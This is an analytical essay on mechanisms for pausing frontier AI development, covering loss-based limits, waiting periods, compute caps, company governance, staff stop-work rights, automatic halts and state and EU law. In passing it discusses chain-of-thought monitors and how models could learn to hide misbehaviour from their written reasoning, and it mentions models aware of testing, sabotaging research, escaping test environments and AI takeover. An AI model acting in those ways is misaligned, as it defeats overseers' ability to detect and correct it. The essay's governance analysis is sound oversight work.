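If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which here is about 2.9. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens.

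overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, but wrote that he didn't know what they would be. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model in that range gives the right token a typical probability of about one half, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5, though one half has no special significance.

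He also expects current methods of checking models to get worse in that window, and models to become more aware of being tested. His post, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He did not set a number for the first limit.

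The design has an advantage over the frameworks in the table in pushing companies to act, because researchers can forecast loss before a training run. A company would know months ahead that its next model would cross the limit, and could move people to monitoring research in time. Larkfield, by contrast, learned that it had a problem only after it had trained the model.

The time available might be short. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the faster rate, compared with almost three years at the slower one. The recent trend is uncertain because OpenAI measured it on a small set of test data. In *OpenAI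 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, but doubted that it was.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes them. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results. Developers can change the figure by training the model or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

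The models he chose illustrate the first point well. AECI is the index of general capability he used, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable than the other two. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is stronger. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140.

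Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would, particularly once a limit left developers with no other way to improve their models. Developers would presumably put more into reinforcement learning than they do now, so progress under the limit could be faster than estimated.

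Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a limit on average loss per token first. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. The arithmetic is simple, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the effect.

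The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Applying the same limit to every company would require a shared test, and companies would have an unusual incentive to do badly on it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily raise its measured perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that such sabotage would be simple, but thought most other measures were even easier to manipulate.

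Kaplan proposes instead to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. This proposal answers Mowshowitz, who had complained four days earlier that Anthropic hadn't named a concrete alternative. Using several measures would catch a model like o3, but it would also give a company more to argue about, unless the rule fixed in advance what happens when one measure crosses its limit and the others don't.

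Neither proposal settles what ends the halt. Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will find out soon. "A successor" to today's monitors could catch nearly all misbehaviour or be only slightly better than the last. If the trigger is precise but the milestone is vague, the company will stop, but people will argue about when it can start again.

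### Waiting periods

A waiting period avoids that argument because it ends on a set date. Amodei wants a law barring developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. In Anthropic's own trial, the wait lasts 14 days for each model that advances the frontier and covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

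The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much delay this would cause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. He estimated that the rule would then delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if the company kept to them throughout, would delay the same two events by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime.

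In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so this is not independent confirmation. The figures are medians or single results from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland stresses how wide the range is. Gould and Bostock attribute the small effect to researchers continuing to work during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That explanation doesn't depend on the forecasting model.

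Häggström found a 14-day halt so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. It would certainly do little to slow development, but Lifland thought it useful as practice.

A fixed wait gives nobody a reason to finish safety work early, because finishing early doesn't shorten the wait. It may still help safety researchers, because the trial bars the new model only from capabilities work. For two weeks, they can use the company's best tool while capabilities researchers can't. This gives capabilities researchers a reason to describe their projects as safety research, and many projects really are a bit of both. Under Amodei's proposed law, a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

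The AI Futures Project prefers longer waits, which would change more. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before its developer's own researchers could use it for AI research, and a model disposed to sabotage research or shape its successor would get the chance later.

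### Safety-gated halts or limits on computing power

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both favour waiting periods, but of different lengths. They also disagree about what else should slow development. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project would limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable.

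The argument for Amodei's design is that it rewards safety work, as the AI Futures Project itself argued in August. If a company may continue only while its risk is low, it has reason to choose a safer but more expensive way of building models, to pay for monitoring, and to give somebody the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaves. A constant limit on computing power offers no such reward, and most of the time it gains comes early, when models are weaker and extra time is less valuable. The group concluded that a well-run system of risk assessments would be ideal, though it would take longer to prepare and be harder to run competently.

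By November its members were arguing against relying on such a system now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, maintains that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. The August proposal's example target was a risk of irreversible AI takeover of roughly 1% a month for each company. To enforce that, assessors would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk for an event that has never happened.

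Westover also objects to waiting for danger before slowing down, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Thieves could steal a company's methods long before any one model was too dangerous to deploy, and other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A halt commitment can also discourage a company from running the tests that the commitment depends on. Westover argues that if a bad result can stop development, staff have a reason not to release models, or run them on tasks, where they might be seen to misbehave.

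*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a limit on computing power might work. A company logs every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type and hours. It classifies each job by whether it helps make models more capable, and publishes the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In the paper's illustration, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps earning money from its existing models, which makes the limit easier to bear than a halt. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should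 use it to set up something more durable.

An auditor can count chip-hours more easily than judge whether a model is safe, but classifying those hours still takes judgement. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. That error is small compared with a cut from 64% to 19%, but it is a large fraction of a 15% limit.

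The limit also creates problems for safety work. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer, so such work would have to compete for the restricted 15% with projects that promise a better product. Purely protective research would face no limit, but a company might still prefer to use the spare chips to serve paying customers. The AI Futures Project's August version addressed this by reserving a share of computing power, perhaps 25%, for safety research whose results and code the company must publish. A company that used this share to improve its products would be paying for research that benefits its competitors.

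In Larkfield's terms, D is the number of weeks of delay that safety work avoids. A fixed limit on computing power makes D zero. A halt that ends when safety improves makes D positive, but only if somebody can recognise the improvement. Otherwise, the easiest way to end the halt is to persuade the auditors that safety has improved. The better kind of halt may therefore depend on the danger. Outside experts can test whether one employee can copy a model's weights, so a company could reasonably have to wait until the experts' attempts to do so fail. For a danger that nobody can yet test for, such as a model that conceals its aims, a fixed limit seems safer because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether safety has improved.

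## Who inside a company can order a halt, and who can contest the decision?

At Larkfield, the chief security officer can start a halt alone, but only the board can end it. Anthropic and OpenAI leave both decisions mainly to the executives who run the business. Their directors can overrule or replace those executives, but they normally review decisions rather than make them.

| Step | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) |
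|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Internal experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it | Staff test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders |
| Decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, which may reject the group's recommendation |
| Overrule | The board; in one situation the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
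| Change the policy | The two executives propose, and the board approves after consulting the trust | The group recommends and leadership decides |

OpenAI's arrangements may be about to change. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that the company planned to revise its framework.

### Anthropic's executives

Suppose testers at Anthropic find that a new model is far better than the last one at helping to design a pathogen. Under the policy that the company adopted in July 2026, its experts assess the danger and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in the evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go on developing or releasing the model. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism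 to the board and the trust. A tester who thinks the model is too dangerous can get that objection to the directors, but only after the executives have decided.

The chief executive and the RSO both have to approve the report, so either could presumably hold up a model by refusing. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. The chief executive has more power, but would probably have to explain to the board why the RSO hadn't signed.

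The RSO has several jobs that can conflict. The RSO approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. If a clause is ambiguous, the same person can settle what it means and then approve a launch that depends on that reading. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of the company, which gave them the standing to resist a chief executive but also a very large stake in the company's success.

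The directors may also hear about a model late. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff could be using the model throughout. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable. This helps hold executives to account, but it comes too late to stop them.

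The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report beforehand in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This gives the trust a direct veto. But the executives are in the best position to say whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major role", and they can avoid the vote by arguing that the model's own risk is low. The policy's remaining promises to delay development also depend on judgments about competitors, such as whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

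Anthropic can change its rules fairly easily. Its board must approve each change, but the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, whereas Larkfield's board has to give 30 days' notice. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. One revision gave the trust more power. Another narrowed the group entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

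### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of that vote. Existing trustees appoint new ones to one-year terms and can renew them, so a trustee who wants to stay on has to satisfy the other trustees rather than Anthropic's management or investors.

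That makes the trustees the people in Anthropic's structure with the least to gain from a launch, but they have little direct say in whether it happens. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, by Popular AI (2026), notes that Anthropic's share prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Outside the one case where they have a veto, trustees who wanted a halt would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to instruct the chief executive or find a new one. This could work against a company that had been careless for months, but it is a slow way to stop a release that is days away.

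The trust must also fill its board seats to hold a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the company sold shares to the public, the chief executive broke ties, so he could have cast the deciding vote on a challenge to his own decision.

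The trustees would also need to know enough to object. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have plenty of experience running institutions and weighing risk, but none is known for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

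If trustees can't judge a model themselves, they depend on what the executives tell them. Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026, when it promised the trust regular briefings and allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It doesn't have to hold back the model in the meantime, though it says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report.

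Others can in turn overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the share sale, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter and supposed it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) creates a class of shares for employees that carries votes on limited matters but no claim on profits.

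Employees are probably better able than outside investors to recognise a dangerous model, and some joined Anthropic because they worry about such models. But many employees also own ordinary shares. If the trust tried to impose a long halt that most staff thought unnecessary, the employees whose work it had stopped would help decide whether the halt succeeded.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers all the available evidence as well as the scores and decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. The group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It may recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendations.

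The group's members are themselves company leaders, so its advice is a second opinion from inside management. OpenAI also asks them to make their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That instruction is sensible for most launches, but anyone arguing against a halt can cite it. Employees can, however, ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so an executive who rejected the group's advice would have to expect colleagues to find out.

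OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is further from management. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee, appointed Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair, and gave it authority to delay a release until its safety concerns had been addressed. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 confirmed that the committee could halt a release. The committee could act faster than Anthropic's trust because its chair is a specialist and its power applies directly to models.

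Those powers concern release, however. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level takes effect only if the advisory group finds that a model is Critical and leadership then accepts the finding. This became a practical issue in August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. When the evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends heavily on who judges it.

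Google DeepMind has published much less about who decides. The February 2025 edition of its framework named three internal councils, joined by "and/or", that might review the response to a dangerous model, so it is unclear which of them has to agree. Google DeepMind's parent company can also overrule it. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. An employee who disagreed with a council's decision could appeal to more senior managers, but would have no body like Anthropic's trust to turn to.

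### Pay and promotion

There seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has tied anyone's pay or promotion to reaching a safety milestone. Anthropic promises in its policy to publish grades for progress on its safety goals, but doesn't attach money to them. A manager whose team finishes a safeguard early may well be rewarded, but nothing the companies have published lets managers or outsiders count on it.

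The financial interest in launching is much easier to see. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the $83 offer price. If a halt reduced the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the loss on what they keep would be about $200 million.

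The founders can still order a halt. A catastrophe caused by one of Anthropic's models would cost the company much more than 5% of its value, and Amodei announced the delay to pretraining in the same month that the company went public. But a shareholder who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a financial reason to treat it as safe, and who decides matters most in uncertain cases. Staff who own shares have the same reason, though with less money at stake, and now that the shares trade publicly, they can see how the market reacts to a delay the same day.

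Other companies have tied pay to safety. In May 2024, after severe criticism of its security, Microsoft said it would base part of its top executives' pay on progress towards security milestones. That August it told employees that their performance reviews would also cover security. These policies go further than the 2002 halt, which relied on a direct order from Gates, but there is no good evidence yet on whether they have changed how employees behave.

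Such a bonus went wrong at the offshore drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died in April 2010 when its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded. Transocean still told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, measured by the frequency and potential severity of its accidents, and it paid executives bonuses based partly on that measure. After a public outcry, executives gave the safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI company that paid people for passing a safety test would face the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, and it wouldn't even have an accident rate to use. Paying members of a safety team the same whether or not they recommend a launch may be more modest but safer.

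### How staff can push back

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't work under the RSO. A complaint about the RSO must go to a board member, though others may receive it too. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not it found them justified. In February 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic also lists an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

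These arrangements cover fewer disputes than they might appear to. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version of the reporting policy applied only to breaches of the RSP, and that other misconduct came under policies Anthropic hadn't published. An employee can report that executives skipped a required step. But if the executives followed every step and decided that the risk was acceptable, an employee who thinks they were badly wrong has no breach to report. The fewer fixed requirements a policy contains, the more disputes will be of this kind. At Anthropic, these disputes belong in the internal criticism that goes to the board with each Risk Report.

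A company can also find breaches through its own reviews, though it may respond by relaxing the rule. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the old interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible. The lapse was trivial and the company deserves some credit for publishing it, but the people who had missed the deadline also helped decide that it was too short.

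OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about its framework through a general reporting policy, and the company promises to track and investigate them. Anonymity may not protect staff much at either company, because if only four people ran the test in question, their manager can probably guess who complained.

Staff can also take their concerns to the public. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could make it harder for employees, candidates or former employees to publicly raise safety concerns about the company. Anyone who does sign a non-disparagement clause with Anthropic may still raise such concerns and may reveal that the clause exists. The right to reveal the clause matters because, in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or mention the agreement, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI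 then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Staff still may not reveal trade secrets, and legal protection for whistleblowers is a separate matter.

An employee's last resort is to resign. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. His departure drew attention to the problem but removed a senior critic from the company's meetings. One resignation is unlikely to stop a launch unless the person is very hard to replace.

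Staff can force a board to reverse its decision if most of them threaten to leave. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was about trust in Altman, not about halting a model. But it showed that a board's legal power to overrule an executive may have little effect if the staff side with the executive, particularly when, as at OpenAI, a planned sale of their shares is at stake. A board that intends to enforce a halt therefore needs much of the staff to think the halt is justified.

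Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed, but this is hard to establish because the security incidents that prompted the letter were themselves a good reason to pause. The letter also doesn't show what happens when staff want a halt and their executives don't, because Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it too, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

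### Automatic halts

All these ways of objecting require someone to start an argument with a more powerful colleague. An automatic halt avoids this by stopping the work unless someone can justify continuing.

OpenAI introduced a procedure for stopping runs in August 2026, after an incident involving its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that chain-of-thought monitors read a model's written reasoning, while other monitors watch its internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity. The run stops unless the teams can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

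Nolan calls this an automatic pause, but Fortune (2026) reported that the procedures call for the teams themselves to pause the run. The rule is automatic in the sense that staff who are still unsure after half an hour must stop, without having to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify it. Anthropic's system leaves even less to people, because it blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task, and then alerts a human. However, it ends only that task, while OpenAI's rule can stop a whole training run.

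The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Several later testified that they had felt they were being asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They couldn't prove it, their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It also protects whoever stops the run from having to defend a personal judgment to the research director.

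Companies can tolerate such a rule largely because the halts are short. At Larkfield's invented rate of $200 million a week, an hour's pause costs about $1.2 million, which a company might let the engineer on duty spend on a false alarm. A three-month halt would cost about $2.6 billion, and it is hard to imagine any board leaving that decision to a timer. Automatic rules are good for interrupting a run that is going wrong, but they probably can't replace a decision by executives or directors about whether to build the next model.

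They also leave more room for judgment than the name suggests. Someone has to set the monitor's sensitivity, choose which runs it covers and decide what counts as a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, so a manager who is short of chips has a reason to want less of it. Staff may also get used to dismissing alerts. If Larkfield's monitor raised 20 alerts a day and one in 1,000 was real, the real ones would come about seven weeks apart on average. By then staff would expect every alert to be false, and they would have only 30 minutes to recognize a real one.

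A halt can't start if the monitor misses the problem. Fortune cites research by Anthropic and others that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. Developers could accidentally make this worse, because a team that keeps losing time to alerts has an incentive to train the model until the alerts stop. That training might remove the bad behaviour, or it might only teach the model to keep it out of its written reasoning. Pachocki said that OpenAI was aware of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

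### Stop-work authority

Ordinary workers in factories and on oil rigs have long had the right to stop work. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call the team leader. If they can't fix the problem by the time the car reaches a set point, the line stops automatically. The worker only has to ask for help, not decide whether to stop the line. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has much the same design.

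US rules for offshore oil and gas go further. Since 2013, operators have had to give everyone on a rig the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Only a designated person with final authority over the facility can allow work to resume, and the operator must record that decision in writing, which makes that person accountable for it.

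People who have a formal right to stop work may not use it. The crew of Deepwater Horizon had that right on the day of the explosion. They ran a pressure test on the well and got abnormal readings, but they convinced themselves that the readings had a harmless explanation and the well was safe, so they carried on.

People also keep quiet about dangers they do see. Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 airline crew members about past situations in which they had thought speaking up was necessary for safety. The crew members had spoken up only about half the time. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of damaging relationships and of being punished. They stayed silent even though airlines train crews to speak up and their own lives were at risk. The figures rely on memory, but people are perhaps more likely to forget a time they kept quiet than to invent one.

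Weber and colleagues studied what helps and hinders workers in stopping unsafe work. The title of their 2018 paper in *Safety Science* begins, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." A company can sincerely tell its staff to stop whenever they are worried and still expect them to finish on time, which leaves each worker to resolve the contradiction alone.

AI staff would find such a right harder to use in some ways. A rig worker can often see or hear that something is wrong, and is in danger personally. An AI engineer may have only an odd test score and a worry about what strangers might do with the model next year. The offshore rules require an imminent danger, and the engineer can't honestly call that one. Few rig workers doubt that wells can explode, but AI staff may disagree about whether the danger exists at all.

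In other ways it would be easier, because pausing a training run doesn't injure anyone and engineers can usually restart it from a saved copy with little lost work. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework gives ordinary employees the authority to pause a run, though OpenAI's monitoring procedure gives the teams that answer alerts something close to it. A company could let any researcher pause a run for a few hours and require someone from outside the project to approve the restart. At Larkfield's rate, a four-hour pause would cost about $5 million. How the company treated the first person to pause a run over what turned out to be a false alarm would be important, because everyone else would be watching.

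## What outside the company can hold it to its word?

Larkfield's board must give 30 days' notice before it changes the company's policy. But the notice period is part of the policy, so the board could abolish it with 30 days' notice and then change everything else without any. Any rule a company writes for itself has this weakness. A promise to the public usually isn't a contract, so outsiders can't sue a company for replacing it with a weaker one. Anthropic changed its policy five times between February and July 2026.

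A law or an outside auditor can create consequences for a company that breaks its own rule. The company can often avoid them by changing the rule first, so the harder test of any outside constraint is how it applies to changes to the rule.

### California and New York

Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that governments had set up only a few frameworks for general-purpose AI, and that these focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same focus. Its main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trained an equally capable model with less computing power could escape most of these duties.

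SB 53 requires such a company to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects model weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must then follow that framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the law doesn't require the framework to include a halt, so a company that has written that it "may consider" a pause can comply by considering one.

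The company can also change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days afterwards. If Larkfield had promised no notice period, its board could raise the threshold from three break-ins to five on 11 March, start pretraining on 1 April and publish the change and its reasons on 10 April. Because Larkfield did promise notice, and SB 53 requires it to follow its own framework, skipping the notice would presumably break the law. So the law enforces whatever level of strictness a company chooses. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend a less strict framework, since the company could be fined for breaking each precise clause it includes.

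The fines are small compared with the cost of delay. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is what about 50 minutes of delay would cost Larkfield at the hypothetical rate of $200 million a week. Fines for several violations could add up, and a false statement about compliance may be a violation too. Even so, a board comparing the fines with the cost of weeks of delay would ignore them and worry about the investigation and the press coverage.

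SB 53 may do more through its whistleblower protections. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that anyone broke a rule. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's own reporting policy, which covers only breaches.

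New York's legislature went further than California in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act that December in exchange for amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

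### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or the economy. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to Meta.

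Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closer to a halt commitment than anything in the American laws. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must reduce them before proceeding, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must then reassess the risks.

The old weakness remains because the company still writes and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable, but the European Commission's AI Office can object. A signatory must give the office its full framework, and every update, within five business days of confirming them. If Larkfield raised its threshold to five break-ins, the office could conclude that the new framework no longer met the AI Act's requirements.

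| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to; others must show compliance another way |
| How it may amend | Freely, publishing changes and reasons within 30 days | Much the same | Freely, but it must explain changes to the AI Office |
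| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | Leaves them to the state's general labour law | The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the act |
| Can an official order a halt? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

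The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If Larkfield's annual turnover were $30 billion, the largest fine would be $900 million, about as much as four and a half weeks of delay would cost. A board would have to take that seriously, though a three-month halt would cost almost three times as much. Losing European customers would add to the pressure. But the power to withdraw a model concerns the European market, so it would be much less useful against pretraining, or against a model that Larkfield used only in its American offices.

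Each of these laws depends on someone finding out what happened inside the company. Accusations that developers have already broken these laws depend largely on what the frameworks required and who could tell whether the developers had complied.

### Embedded evaluators

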